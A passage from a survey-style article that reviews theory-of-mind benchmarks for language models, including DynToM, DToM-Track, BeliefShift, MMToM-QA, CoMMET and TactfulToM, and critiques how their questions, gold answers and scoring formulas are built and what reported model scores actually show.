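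A model that matches thoughts to lines by topic could also score well without noticing that any of Mara's beliefs had changed.

No ToMATO question requires the model to compare two moments, such as by saying whether Mara changed her mind, what changed it, or what she believed before. The questions are therefore static, even though they cover many points in a conversation. Nguyen and colleagues include a similar type of question in DToM-Track, about what someone believed at a given turn, but count it separately from their three types about belief updates.

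ToMATO's method records seven thoughts for each character, so researchers could search these for genuine changes and write questions about them. They would then have to decide whether two differently worded thoughts conflict. Nguyen and colleagues avoid much of this problem by planning the changes in advance.

### Other omissions

ToMATO's conversations have only two speakers, and each hears everything the other says, so the model never has to work out who was present for a remark. That is the main difficulty in FANToM. In the same October 2026 run, Luna scored 81.9% on ToMATO but only 24.2% on FANToM's two-option belief questions. The second score is far below chance, which means Luna usually chose the answer in which absent characters knew what they had missed. Luna might do better with more reasoning, but its result shows that a model can do well on ToMATO without being able to track who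 knows what.

ToMATO's questions also stop at the second order, while Hi-ToM's belief questions go up to the fourth. Luna got 60.5% of those Hi-ToM questions right. ToMATO's second-order questions cover only what the second speaker thinks about the first speaker's mental state. In the conversation about Ethan's restaurant, no question covers what Liam thinks Ethan feels, even though Liam is trying to find out what is wrong.

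ToMATO excludes two kinds of mental state, percepts and non-literal communication. It could have included the second, since ToMBench tests white lies, hints and social gaffes using text alone. Ethan's claim that "everything's fine" is plainly untrue, and ToMATO's questions can cover how he feels when he says it, but not why he says something he doesn't mean.

Each conversation is only 16 lines long. Liam and Ethan have supposedly been friends for years, but the reader learns almost nothing about that time. A model never has to remember what somebody said weeks ago or notice that a remark is out of character. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an assistant could keep track of a user's wishes over months.

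The tested model also never has to use its answer to predict what Ethan will do or decide what to say to him. Chung and colleagues' results on SimpleToM, a set of short stories, suggest that this omission matters. Luna correctly answered 87.2% of the questions about what a character is aware of, but only 31.0% of those that involve predicting or judging the character's behaviour.

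## Beliefs that change over time: DynToM and DToM-Track

When Mara learns that the concert starts at seven and not at eight, a reader who has followed the conversation should be able to answer four questions:

| Ability | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the current belief | When does Mara now think the concert starts? | At seven |
| Recalling the prior belief | When did she think it started before that? | At eight |
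| Dating the change | On which turn did she change her mind? | The fourth |
| Explaining the change | What changed her mind? | Her friend checked the ticket |

A static question at the end of the conversation tests only whether a model can state Mara's current belief. A program that names the last clock time mentioned would answer "seven" whether or not she had known the right time all along. It could not infer that she has probably told her sister to come at eight.

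### DynToM: five scenes with a planned trajectory

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind*, introduced DynToM, a benchmark of 1,100 stories with five linked scenes each. They made the stories and questions in four steps:

1. A program picks one of 261 locations, such as a temple or a repair shop, and gives two characters names, jobs, levels of education and personalities. GPT-4 Turbo describes how they know each other. Four people check the results and discard anything that even one of them finds unrealistic. They kept 92%.
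2. GPT-4 Turbo plans what the main character believes, feels, intends and does in each scene, and what causes each change. The plan follows a simple psychological model in which beliefs affect emotions, beliefs and emotions affect intentions, and all three lead to actions. The checkers rate each plan out of five for coherence, rationality and authenticity, and discard it if it averages below four. They kept 85.4%.
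3. GPT-4 Turbo writes each scene, with a short background and a few lines of dialogue. The checkers rate the scenes in a similar way. They kept 88.7%.
4. Templates turn each plan into 71 questions, or 78,100 in total. The checkers rate whether questions are clear and answerable, and the researchers regenerate those below four. Four people rating every question would have had to make over 300,000 judgments, so they may have checked only some.

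One story is about John, who teaches people to operate machinery at a community centre, and his colleague Beverly, who has a doctorate.

| Scene | What John believes | How he feels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beverly might think less of him because he has less education | Insecure |
| 2 | She respects his skills | Proud |
| 3 | She might now expect more of him | Pressured |
| 4 | She appreciates his honesty | Valued |
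| 5 | They can take their work to a larger audience | Excited |

The templates produce four types of question. Xiao and colleagues call the first type "understanding" and the other three "transformation".

| Type | Example | Questions per story |
|---|---|---|
| A state in one scene | What is John's belief in scene 1? | 20 |
| Whether it changed | Does his belief change from scene 1 to scene 2, and if so, from what to what? | 16 |
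| Why it changed | Why does his belief change from scene 1 to scene 2? | 31 |
| Its whole course | How does his belief change across the five scenes? | 4 |

With four states and four steps between scenes, the published template allows only 16 "why" questions, which leaves the other 15 unaccounted for. Those probably concern how one state affects another within a scene, since the plan has 15 such links, three in each of five scenes. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) also describes some of DynToM's questions as about relations within a scene. If so, about a fifth of the benchmark counts as "transformation" without involving any change over time.

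DynToM covers three of the four abilities. The model reads all five scenes before it answers, so a question about John's belief in scene 1 tests recall of a prior belief. The "why" questions test explanation. No question requires the model to work out when a change happened, because each one names the scenes to compare.

A reader rarely has to infer John's state of mind, because the narrator describes it. For example, the background to scene 2 says that Beverly's praise has made him more confident. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that models can answer many of the single-scene questions by matching the wording.

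Most of John's beliefs also don't replace one another. He changes his mind about Beverly's opinion of him between scenes 1 and 2, but afterwards he could believe at once that she respects his skills, expects more of him and appreciates his honesty. A "change" in DynToM is often just the next thing a character thinks, as with the thoughts on different turns in ToMATO.

### GPT-4o's fall from 81% to 45%

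Ten graduate students answered questions about 330 of the stories and averaged 77.7%. GPT-4o scored 64.0%, the best of ten models from 2024 or earlier.

| | People, one scene | People, change | GPT-4o, one scene | GPT-4o, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 83.8% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 44.5% |
| Emotion | 89.5% | 78.7% | 91.7% | 45.8% |
| Intention | 79.0% | 73.8% | 87.5% | 51.9% |
| Action | 76.7% | 76.3% | 95.1% | 55.6% |

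GPT-4o did about as well as people or better on single scenes, but its scores fell by 36 to 46 points on questions about change, while people's fell by at most 11. Step-by-step reasoning lowered its overall score to 61.1%.

The ten students' overall scores varied widely around the human average, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points, so one or two of the students probably did no better than GPT-4o. If they divided the 23,430 questions evenly, each student answered more than 2,300, and boredom may have caused some of their mistakes.

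The weakest models did worse than guessing. The eight options for a single-scene question are the correct answer, the character's three other states in that scene, and the same kind of state in the four other scenes, so guessing would score 12.5%. A small version of DeepSeek-V2 scored between 2.8% and 6.5% on these questions, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. One likely reason is the prompt's instruction to reply with "a, b, c or d", even though the questions have more than four options. The ten models averaged 33.0%, which is 44.7 points below people. Xiao and colleagues emphasise this gap, but part of it comes from formatting.

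Xiao and colleagues also examined whether GPT-4o answered questions about the individual scenes correctly when it got a change wrong. They matched each question about change with the simpler questions it depended on, such as what John believed in each of the two scenes. GPT-4o answered all the simpler questions correctly in at most 35% of cases. But its 80.9% accuracy on single-scene beliefs means it must have got both beliefs right for more than half of all neighbouring pairs of scenes, however its errors were spread. The simpler questions must therefore cover more than the two beliefs being compared, so the analysis can't show how often GPT-4o got both beliefs right and still missed the change.

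### Why the "why" questions are hard

Newer models do much better. *Beyond Large Language Models* (Wang and Tong, 2026) tested four of them on 20 DynToM stories in October 2026. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 84.35%, higher than the students' average on their larger sample. But it scored only 43.75% on the "why" questions.

That percentage is exactly 140 out of 320, which fits 16 "why" questions for each of 20 stories. If this is right, Gemini's difficulty was almost entirely with these questions, since it answered about 96% of the other 1,100 correctly, including those on whether and how a state had changed.

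The fault may lie partly in the gold answers. In a story that Xiao and colleagues print in full, Melissa is anxious because she believes nobody expects her to succeed. After a talk with her friend Jerry, she starts to believe that people care about her, and the narrator says that this makes her feel optimistic. The question is why her emotion changed, and there are 16 options. Two of them are:

- "Positive interaction with Jerry affects her emotions."
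- "Jerry's conversation influences her belief."

The first is the gold answer. The second is at least as good, since the narrator says the conversation changed her belief and the belief changed her mood. It also fits the benchmark's psychological model, in which beliefs affect emotions. A careful reader could choose either. But only the gold answer, out of 16 options, contains the word "emotions", so a program that looked for the mental state named in the question would get this item right.

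One item can't show how common this is. However, a system by Wang and Tong scored 97.5% on the "why" questions, so the gold answers must follow some regular pattern. Their system has a language model work through how each event shapes a character's interpretation, thoughts and feelings before answering. This may help the model understand the characters, or it may just bring its answers closer to the chain of causes that GPT-4 Turbo followed when planning the stories.

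Saxena and colleagues tested three small open models on 3,000 DynToM questions with seven or eight options each. Qwen2.5 7B scored 35.7%, Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.7%, and GPT-oss-20B scored 13.0%, which is about chance. Giving the models a table of the characters' annotated mental states raised the scores only to 42.2%, 22.0% and 14.5%. Since the table shows what each character believed in each scene, trouble inferring those beliefs can't explain most of the remaining errors. The models evidently struggled to compare entries, or even to choose the option that matched one.

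### DToM-Track: changes at known turns

Nguyen and colleagues built DToM-Track from conversations instead of narrated scenes, in five steps:

1. A language model writes a scenario with two characters, each of whom knows something that the other does not. The plan specifies who will change their mind, on which turn, for what reason, and what the old and new beliefs are.
2. Copies of Llama-3-70B play the characters for ten turns, using inner-speech prompting as in ToMATO. Changes happen on turn 4 or later. On the planned turn, the prompt tells the model to put the new belief into its private thought and to signal it aloud with a set phrase, such as "Actually", "Wait" or "I mistakenly said X, but it's actually Y".
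3. A belief tracker stores every thought. It notes the turn, the kind of mental state, whether a later thought has replaced it, and what the earlier thought was.
4. Templates turn the record into multiple-choice questions with four options.
5. Language models check that the planned changes took place, and that each question is clear, has a correct gold answer and has plausible distractors.

In the paper's example, Alex wants to book a table at Bella's Bistro for an anniversary dinner, and assumes that the restaurant takes same-day bookings. Ben, the manager, knows that it requires 24 hours' notice. Alex learns this by turn 4. The same four beliefs serve as options for two questions:

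| Option | What did Alex believe about reservations before turn 3? | What does Alex believe after turn 4? |
|---|---|---|
| The restaurant accepts same-day bookings | Gold answer | Distractor |
| It requires 24 hours' notice | Distractor | Gold answer |
| It only takes bookings online | Distractor | Distractor |
| No reservation is necessary | Distractor | Distractor |

A third question is about when Alex's belief changed. The options are turn 2, turns 3–4, turn 5, and that it did not change.

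DToM-Track has 5,794 questions of six types. The table shows the average score of six models, all from 2025 or earlier. Guessing would score 25%.

| Type | Template, filled in for Alex | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a change | At which point did Alex update their belief? | 591 | 67.5% |
| Current belief | After the update at turn 4, what is Alex's current belief? | 527 | 63.9% |
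| Belief at a given turn | At turn 2, what was Alex's belief? | 1,807 | 50.1% |
| Second-order belief | At turn 5, what did Ben think Alex believed? | 768 | 47.2% |
| False belief | What did Ben incorrectly assume about Alex's belief? | 1,761 | 44.7% |
| Prior belief | What was Alex's belief before the update at turn 4? | 340 | 27.7% |

Only a quarter of the questions in DToM-Track are about detecting changes, current beliefs or prior beliefs. None of these requires the model to explain a change, so DToM-Track doesn't test the one ability that Gemini still had trouble with on DynToM.

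The models' high score for detecting changes is not very impressive, because the set phrases mark the correct turn. A program that searches for "Actually" or "Wait" might do well without tracking anyone's beliefs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that these phrases may help models, and plan to run tests without them.

The templates are also vaguer than the restaurant example. The example question specifies Alex's belief about reservations, but the published template has a slot only for the kind of mental state. Alex also has beliefs about the food, the price and Ben, so a model may have to work out from the options which belief the question is about.

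The filters leave room for mistakes as well. A conversation passes if the checking model detects every planned change and has an F1 score above 0.5. When it misses nothing, its score is

F1 = 2p / (1 + p),

where p is the share of detected changes that were in the plan. If it finds one planned change and one unplanned one, p is 0.5 and the score is 0.67, so the conversation passes. A character might thus change their mind twice while the plan includes only one of the changes.

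### Recency, interference or a tempting option

Nguyen and colleagues compare the low scores on prior beliefs to two effects from research on human memory. These are recency bias, in which the latest information influences a judgment too much, and interference, in which a new memory makes an old one harder to retrieve. They conclude that models have trouble keeping and retrieving earlier beliefs after an update, and that model size alone doesn't explain this.

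Some models did much worse than guessing. Llama 3.1 8B got 12.1% of the prior-belief questions right, while guessing on 340 questions would nearly always score between 20% and 30%. The model must have favored a wrong option, probably the new belief. In the restaurant example, the question about what Alex believed before lists the new belief, 24 hours' notice, as a wrong option.

The published scores allow a rough test. Suppose that a model ignores the word "before" and answers every prior-belief question as if it were about the current belief. It would then choose the new belief about as often as it does on current-belief questions, and the rest of its answers would be spread over the other three options. Its score would be

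(100% − score on current beliefs) / 3.

| Model | Current beliefs | Prior beliefs | Expected score on prior beliefs if it ignored "before" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.3% | 40.9% | 9.6% |
| Mistral Large | 65.7% | 40.0% | 11.4% |
| Ministral 14B | 64.9% | 30.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.5% | 27.6% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.0% | 15.6% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.9% | 12.1% | 14.0% |

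The two smallest models scored almost exactly what this rule predicts. The other four scored clearly higher, so the word "before" must have affected at least some of their answers. This calculation assumes that the new belief is always among the options. Counting how often each model chose the new belief would settle this, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report those counts.

Model size also seems to matter more than they suggest. All six models did worse on prior beliefs than on current ones, but Llama 3.3 70B got more than three times as many prior-belief questions right as Llama 3.1 8B.

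A model that ignores the word "before" in a question may not have a memory problem, since the whole conversation is in its prompt. The mistake is similar to ignoring "does Anne think" in a second-order question.

Recency bias alone also doesn't explain the other scores well. Models averaged 50.1% on questions about what a character believed at a given turn, and many of those turns must come well before the end. Models seem to have the most difficulty when a newer belief has replaced the old one, which is closer to interference than to recency bias.

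DynToM offers some evidence of interference too. When Xiao and colleagues extended stories to seven scenes, GPT-4o correctly answered 26% of the questions about changes between scenes 3 and 4. Its score rose to 47% when they cut the story off after scene 4, so the later scenes had made the earlier change harder to identify. But for changes between scenes 1 and 2, cutting the story short lowered the score from 56% to 53%, and in the standard five-scene stories it raised scores by three points at most.

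On DynToM, GPT-4o correctly identified what a character believed in a given scene 80.9% of the time, even though the options included the character's later beliefs. The scenes are numbered and the narrator often states the belief, so a model can locate the right scene and often find the answer there.

An experiment about facts rather than beliefs suggests that such labels make a large difference. Song, Zhuang and Shi (2026), in *TEM*, tested whether models could track changes in users' homes, jobs and favourite drinks over several conversations. For example, if a user moved from Shanghai to Chengdu and then to Suzhou, a model should be able to identify Chengdu as the previous home. The table shows how often four models identified the previous home correctly.

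| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full conversations | 58.3% | 96.7% | 73.3% | 91.7% |
| A list of facts in order | 41.7% | 65.0% | 81.7% | 76.7% |
| The same list, with old facts marked "historical" | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |

Marking the old facts raised the scores to nearly 100%, even though it added no new places to the list. The models' main problem was evidently deciding which of several places the question was about. Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 12.1% on prior beliefs in DToM-Track, correctly named the previous home more than half the time from the conversations alone.

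The comparison is limited because a user's home is stated outright, while a belief may only be implied. The models also answered in their own words, without plausible wrong options to choose from. Song and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the right place, so a model that listed every city would have got full marks.

### Whether the prior belief is in the text

The scores on prior beliefs also depend on what the tested models could read. According to the DToM-Track paper, the models receive the "conversation context" and then the question. The paper does not specify whether that context includes the characters' private thoughts, and either would cause problems.

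If the models see the thoughts, a prior-belief question requires them to find a sentence such as "I believe that the restaurant takes same-day bookings". This would make their low scores more surprising and support the idea that the newer thought interferes. But the questions would then do little to test whether models can infer what somebody believes from what they say.

If the models see only the spoken lines, they may be unable to infer some prior beliefs. The characters take turns, and the first two turns are greetings, so a character who changes their mind on turn 4 has spoken only one substantive line before then. Alex might use that line to ask for a table tonight, which would reveal the belief about same-day bookings, or to mention the anniversary, which would not.

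The phrase that marks the change can also make a question easier. "I mistakenly said X, but it's actually Y" contains both the old and the new belief, so a model can find the answer in a single line. A line that begins with "Actually" may contain only the new one. Ten of the 15 set phrases are of this second kind.

The filters should have removed questions that the conversation does not answer, and they may have removed many. Each planned change could produce one question about the prior belief and one about the current belief, but only 340 prior-belief questions survived, compared with 527 current-belief questions. The checking model may often have found no support for the prior belief, which would explain the difference. But if that model could read the private thoughts and the tested models could not, it would have approved questions that they had no way of answering.

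DToM-Track has no human baseline. One would help, because people should also score poorly if the conversations don't reveal the prior beliefs. Nguyen and colleagues say an important next step is to test whether people show the same pattern. Until then, the 27.7% average is good evidence that these models often gave the wrong belief, but weak evidence about why. It also doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

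### Following someone through an argument

In persuasion, one person tries to change the other's mind, so we can expect mental states to shift. *PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about 525 such conversations, with about five exchanges each. In one, Bob wants Alice to join a botanical garden tour, but Alice wants to go shopping. At each stage, the model must say what each character wants, what attitude each thinks the other has, and what each intends.

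Bob, the persuader, wants the same thing throughout. GPT-4o identified the desire of persuaders like him 98.8% of the time, compared with 100% for people. The other character's desire can shift between unlikely to agree, neutral, and likely to agree. GPT-4o identified this desire 50.1% of the time, compared with 84.6% for people. GPT-4o's score was unusually low, as the seven other models scored between 61% and 71%. With step-by-step reasoning, its score rose to 68.7%.

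Models made most of these errors in the middle of conversations, when the character is wavering. They may struggle to follow a change of mind, but the correct label is also least certain at that point. After the second exchange, Alice says the tour sounds interesting but she isn't sure it's worth giving up shopping. The gold label is "neutral". After the third, she says it sounds intriguing but she still wants to go shopping, and the label is "not likely". A reader could easily give both remarks the same label. Three graduate students labelled the first 25 conversations, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled the rest.

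Yu and colleagues also measured how often a model was right about the persuaded character's desire at every stage of a conversation. People managed this in 61.1% of conversations and GPT-4o in 19.4%. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's score fell to 6.6%, even though it answered more of the individual questions correctly. The human score matches 11 conversations out of 18, which would give a 95% interval of about 39% to 80%. People probably follow these shifts better than GPT-4o did, but it's uncertain by how much.

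The questions are static and are repeated at each stage to track a changing mind. None requires a model to say when Alice began to waver or what she wanted earlier.

### A user's opinions over many conversations

Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, followed simulated users through 10 to 50 conversations with an assistant, held at least a day apart. The 2,400 conversation histories cover health, politics, personal values and products. After each conversation, human annotators scored the user's opinions on several issues from −1 to +1, and the tested model had to predict those scores.

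In some conversations, the user learns something new and changes their opinion. The score for tracking these changes is, in essence,

1 − (error in the model's prediction / size of the real change).

If a user's opinion of a treatment falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the model predicts 0.3, the error is 0.1, the real change is 0.6, and the score is 0.83. A model that still predicts 0.8 scores zero.

In other conversations, the user learns nothing new, and the model should not report a change. Myakala and colleagues use a second score for these, meant to show whether a model resists "drift", where an assistant gradually nudges a user towards a different opinion. When models could also search the user's history for the five most relevant earlier conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for tracking changes and 0.61 for resisting drift, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. Myakala and colleagues conclude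 that all seven models they tested face a trade-off between tracking changes and resisting drift.

The other models do not fit this conclusion. Llama-3 8B had the lowest score on both measures, and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked second on both. Across the seven models, those that tracked changes better also tended to score higher on resisting drift.

The drift score looks faulty. The published formula measures how similar the predicted and real changes are in direction, then subtracts that similarity from one. If the user's opinion stays the same, there is no direction to compare, so the similarity is zero and the model gets a perfect score whatever it predicts. If the opinion shifts slightly, a model that correctly predicts the shift gets a score near zero. The models also read conversations that others had already written, so they had no opportunity to influence the user.

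The scores for tracking changes are easier to interpret, but they are a weak measure of memory. GPT-4o scored 0.71 when it saw only the latest conversation, so it could often find the new opinion there without knowing the old one. Searching the history raised the average by 0.09. Recognising a contradiction requires knowing the earlier opinion, but GPT-4o still scored 0.74 without the history, compared with 0.81 with it. Many users must have mentioned their earlier view when they contradicted it.

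## Perception, tactful speech and languages other than English

ToMATO leaves out what characters can see and what they say without meaning it literally. Like most of the benchmarks so far, it is only in English. Other researchers have built tests for perception, nonliteral speech and other languages.

### Searching a kitchen on video

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 600 questions based on 134 videos, made in a household simulator, of a person looking for things at home. For each question, the model gets a clip and a text that describes what is in the apartment and what the person has done. It then chooses between two statements about what the person wants or believes.

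In one clip, Emily walks through the kitchen, passes a wine glass on a table, checks a cabinet and moves on. The model can learn only from the accompanying text that there is a cupcake in the microwave. It has to decide whether she has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass. The answer is the cupcake, because she could see the glass and left it there. This answer is only more likely, not certain, since she might have wanted a different glass.

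A program generated the questions and answers, and 180 online participants tried 120 of the questions. On each question, most participants chose the gold answer. Their accuracy averaged 93.0% with both the text and the video, 82.5% with only the text, and 68.9% with only the video.

GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 44.0%, below the chance level of 50%. When someone looking for a cupcake is about to open a cabinet, the correct answer is that they think there is a cupcake inside, whether or not there is. GPT-4V got 94% of these questions right when the object was there and 13% when it wasn't, so it was apparently reporting what was in the cabinet.

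These questions make up 200 of the 300 belief questions, so a program that always answers "thinks it is there" would score 67% on beliefs without watching anything.

### Helping or hindering

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) added a second person and split the evidence between video and text, so that the text covers events or conversation that the video doesn't. The benchmark has 900 questions with three options each.

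In one item, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica tells him it is in the bedroom cabinet. He looks there and finds nothing. She may have been mistaken or may have misled him on purpose. The question includes the fact that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, so the correct answer is that she is trying to hinder him. Other questions are about what one person thinks another wants. For example, David puts a book on a desk and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. If she is trying to help, she must think he wants it there.

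Eighteen people answered 90 of the questions, with three people on each. The majority chose the gold answer on 98.9% of them.

The table compares people's scores with those of the best-known models of 2024 and of GPT-5.4. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on both benchmarks in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*. The last column shows its scores with their method, PIP-ToM.

| | People | 2024 model | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with PIP-ToM |
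|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA, beliefs | 97.5% | 55.3% (GPT-4V) | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| MMToM-QA, goals | 88.5% | 34.7% (GPT-4V) | 49.7% | 91.3% |
| MuMA-ToM, beliefs | 98.9% | 78.9% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 89.7% | 98.0% |
| MuMA-ToM, helping or hindering | 94.4% | 43.9% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| MuMA-ToM, beliefs about goals | 87.1% | 46.9% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 82.0% | 96.7% |

On its own, GPT-5.4 matches people on MMToM-QA's belief questions but does no better than guessing on the goal questions. With PIP-ToM, its average is slightly above the human average on both benchmarks.

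PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each character has seen, heard and done. It then adjusts the score of each possible answer based on how well the answer fits that record. When Liao and colleagues let GPT-4o use the whole episode instead, its score on MMToM-QA's goal questions fell from 90.3% to 76.0%. They examined 121 questions that only the full method got right. In 62.8% of these, the whole-episode version relied on information that the character didn't have.

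PIP-ToM works from a record of events that already combines the video with the text, so these gains are not evidence of better visual perception. Poor visual perception wasn't the main problem in 2024 either. GPT-4o scored 50.6% on MuMA-ToM from video frames, and only 53.2% when Shi and colleagues gave it a correct list of the actions.

### The apple behind the leaves

In their survey, Chen and colleagues criticised both video benchmarks for using only synthetic videos of households. Some of the same researchers then built *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of illustrated stories. It is based on the Theory of Mind Booklet Task, a set of picture stories that psychologists use with children. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote new stories on the same patterns, and a related model drew the pictures.

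In one story, a child asks Grandpa for the big apple on a tree with three apples, but leaves hide the largest from him. He will pick the medium one, because it is the biggest he can see. The model has to use the picture to work out what is hidden from Grandpa and what "big" means to him.

Most models failed the original version of this item, in which a father can't see the largest of three cookies. GPT-5.4 was among those that said he would pack the large one. When told that he packed the medium one, these models gave reasons such as the large cookie being too big for a snack. That guess would be sensible if they had only the words to go on.

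CoMMET has 591 stories, and a model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question about it correctly, in its own words. Three experts checked the stories and pictures, and about 567 of the 844 pictures needed correcting. Some had put objects in the wrong place, which would have made a question about someone's view unanswerable. These are the scores on the 192 stories that require the pictures:

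| | People | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percepts | 68.8% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| Intentions | 40.0% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| Moral reasoning, belief and knowledge | 25.0% | 71.8% | 66.7% |
| Non-literal communication | 56.3% | 90.7% | 69.8% |
| Overall | 52.0% | 62.5% | 53.7% |

People were ahead only on percepts and intentions, but the human scores come from eight unpaid volunteers. Their 68.8% on percepts matches 11 stories out of 16, which gives a 95% interval of about 44% to 86%, so their lead over Claude there could be due to chance.

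It is also hard to believe that adults understand only half of a set of children's stories. Some volunteers lost credit for short answers. One said that a character acted as he did because he wanted to show his drawing, but didn't mention that it was in the yellow folder. Models tend to write everything out, which helps them under this scoring rule.

### Remarks that go wrong

A faux pas is a remark that the speaker doesn't realise will be unwelcome. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a guest who mentions liking all cakes except apple pie, unaware that the hosts have made one. A reader has to see that the guest didn't know about the pie, and so didn't mean to be rude, but that the hosts may still be hurt.

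*Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the faux pas test that psychologists validated in German. It has ten stories with a faux pas and ten control stories without one. In one faux pas story, Helen's husband is planning a surprise party for her, and Sarah mentions to Helen what she was going to wear to it. Respondents can earn six points on each faux pas story, but only if they recognise that somebody said something they shouldn't have. All 60 points come from these stories, so a model that reports a faux pas in every story would lose no points, and its mistakes would show only if researchers also reported its answers to the control stories.

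A bias of this kind could explain why Llama 2 outperformed people on the faux pas test. According to Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, this was the only test in Strachan and colleagues' battery on which it did so. The speaker in a faux pas story typically doesn't know or has forgotten something important, so a model that readily assumes ignorance will do well. GPT-4, a stronger model, did badly on the gaffe stories that Shapira and colleagues used. Both results are too old to show how current models compare with people.

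The gold answers are also harder to settle than in a story about a moved object, where a program can use a list of who was in the room to work out where Sally will look for her marble. To decide whether a remark was tactless or how much it hurt, someone has to judge what most people would feel. The hosts might, for example, find the comment about apple pie funny. The students who took ToMBench disagreed with its gold answers on about a fifth of the faux pas questions.

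### White lies in TactfulToM

In *TactfulToM*, Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the answers in advance by planning 100 white lies, writing down the lie, the truth and the real reason for lying in each case. GPT-4o then wrote each conversation in stages, with characters leaving and returning as in FANToM. Each stage introduced one part of the plan, and nobody told GPT-4o to write a white lie, so the result depended less on its own understanding of such lies.

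In the example the paper prints in full, Pearl steps out to make a phone call. While she is away, Jamey tells Marithza that upscale restaurants are expensive and casual places are better. Pearl comes back and suggests a new Italian restaurant for the weekend. Jamey says it sounds amazing but that work makes it impossible.

The model has to say why Jamey told Pearl this. The gold answer is that Jamey wanted to decline without making her feel bad about choosing an expensive restaurant. One of the wrong options is that Jamey really does have to work, and nothing in the conversation rules this out. Jamey could dislike expensive restaurants and also have to work that weekend. The gold answer is correct only because the researchers planned the lie, much as a gold answer in ToMATO is correct because a model wrote down that thought.

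Some of the conversations are designed to leave out the truth so that the lie is harder to detect. DeepSeek-V3 recognised 79% of the lies as false when the conversation contradicted them, but only 35% when it didn't. Liu and colleagues conclude that models rely on contradictions and have trouble inferring a lie from its motive. But when nothing in the conversation contradicts the lie, "I can't tell" may be the more careful answer.

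Graduate students reviewed the plans for the lies. Then 21 online workers, selected from 79 candidates, checked whether the conversations were coherent and the white lies believable. Three workers checked each conversation, and none received more than one objection. These checks did not cover each gold answer separately, but twelve people also answered questions about 15 of the conversations, and their scores suggest that people usually agree with the gold answers. The table compares their scores with those of two models that reasoned step by step. Some of the models' scores are combined from the published results for each level of difficulty.

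| | People | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the statement true? | 92.1% | 71% | 58% |
| Why did the speaker say it? | 94.7% | 53.6% | 75.0% |
| Who knows whether it was true? | 90.7% | 7% | 27% |

People answered the questions about each conversation as a set, so they may have guessed from a question about motives that somebody was lying. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The last row overstates the models' difficulty, because an answer counts only if it lists every character correctly.

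The answer options also helped the models. When they had to explain the lie in their own words, DeepSeek-V3, which graded the explanations, accepted 17% of GPT-4o's and 26% of its own.

All the models tested in TactfulToM date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. On CoMMET's stories that combine non-literal speech with emotion, such as those about sarcasm, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 95.2% when given the pictures, compared with 87.5% for people. Those stories are much shorter than TactfulToM's conversations, so the result doesn't show that the gap on white lies has closed.

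### The same questions in five languages

*XToM* contains 300 stories or conversations from each of three English benchmarks, ToMi, FANToM and NegotiationToM. The NegotiationToM conversations are between people bargaining over camping supplies. GPT-4o translated the material into Chinese, German, French and Japanese, and the benchmark has 3,023 questions in each language. The researchers also replaced the characters' names with "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, because English names might affect the answers.

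Three native speakers of each language corrected the translations and scored them for quality:

quality = 100 × (1 − penalty points / number of words)

More serious errors get more penalty points. A text with five penalty points per 100 words scores 95, the lowest passing score. The corrected versions averaged above 98 in every language. The same 12 people seem to have both corrected and scored the translations, so they may have been lenient.

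The researchers measured consistency by checking whether a model gave the same answer to a question in every language. On FANToM, models were accurate and consistent on questions of fact, so they could evidently read all five languages, but they were much less accurate and consistent on questions about beliefs.

Lower consistency partly follows from lower accuracy. If a model answers a two-option question correctly with probability a in each of two languages, and its errors are independent, its answers agree with probability

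a² + (1 − a)².

This is about 90% for a model that is right 95% of the time and 52% for one that is right 60% of the time. But accuracy doesn't fully explain consistency, because the models that were more accurate about beliefs were not reliably more consistent.

The best language also varied from model to model. On FANToM's belief questions, DeepSeek R1 scored 84.3% in Chinese and 75.5% in English, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.8% in English and 42.1% in Japanese. GPT-4o scored 11 points higher in Japanese than in Chinese. A poor Japanese translation should have hurt every model, so bad translations are unlikely to be the main cause of these differences.

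Some of the differences on ToMi may come from memorization. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o 100 times for an example from ToMi, its answer matched the benchmark's stories 36 times in English and nine times in French. They found no matches for FANToM or NegotiationToM.

XToM reports no human scores, so it can't show whether models trail people in any of the languages. Its newest models are from 2025.

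### What a translation keeps fixed

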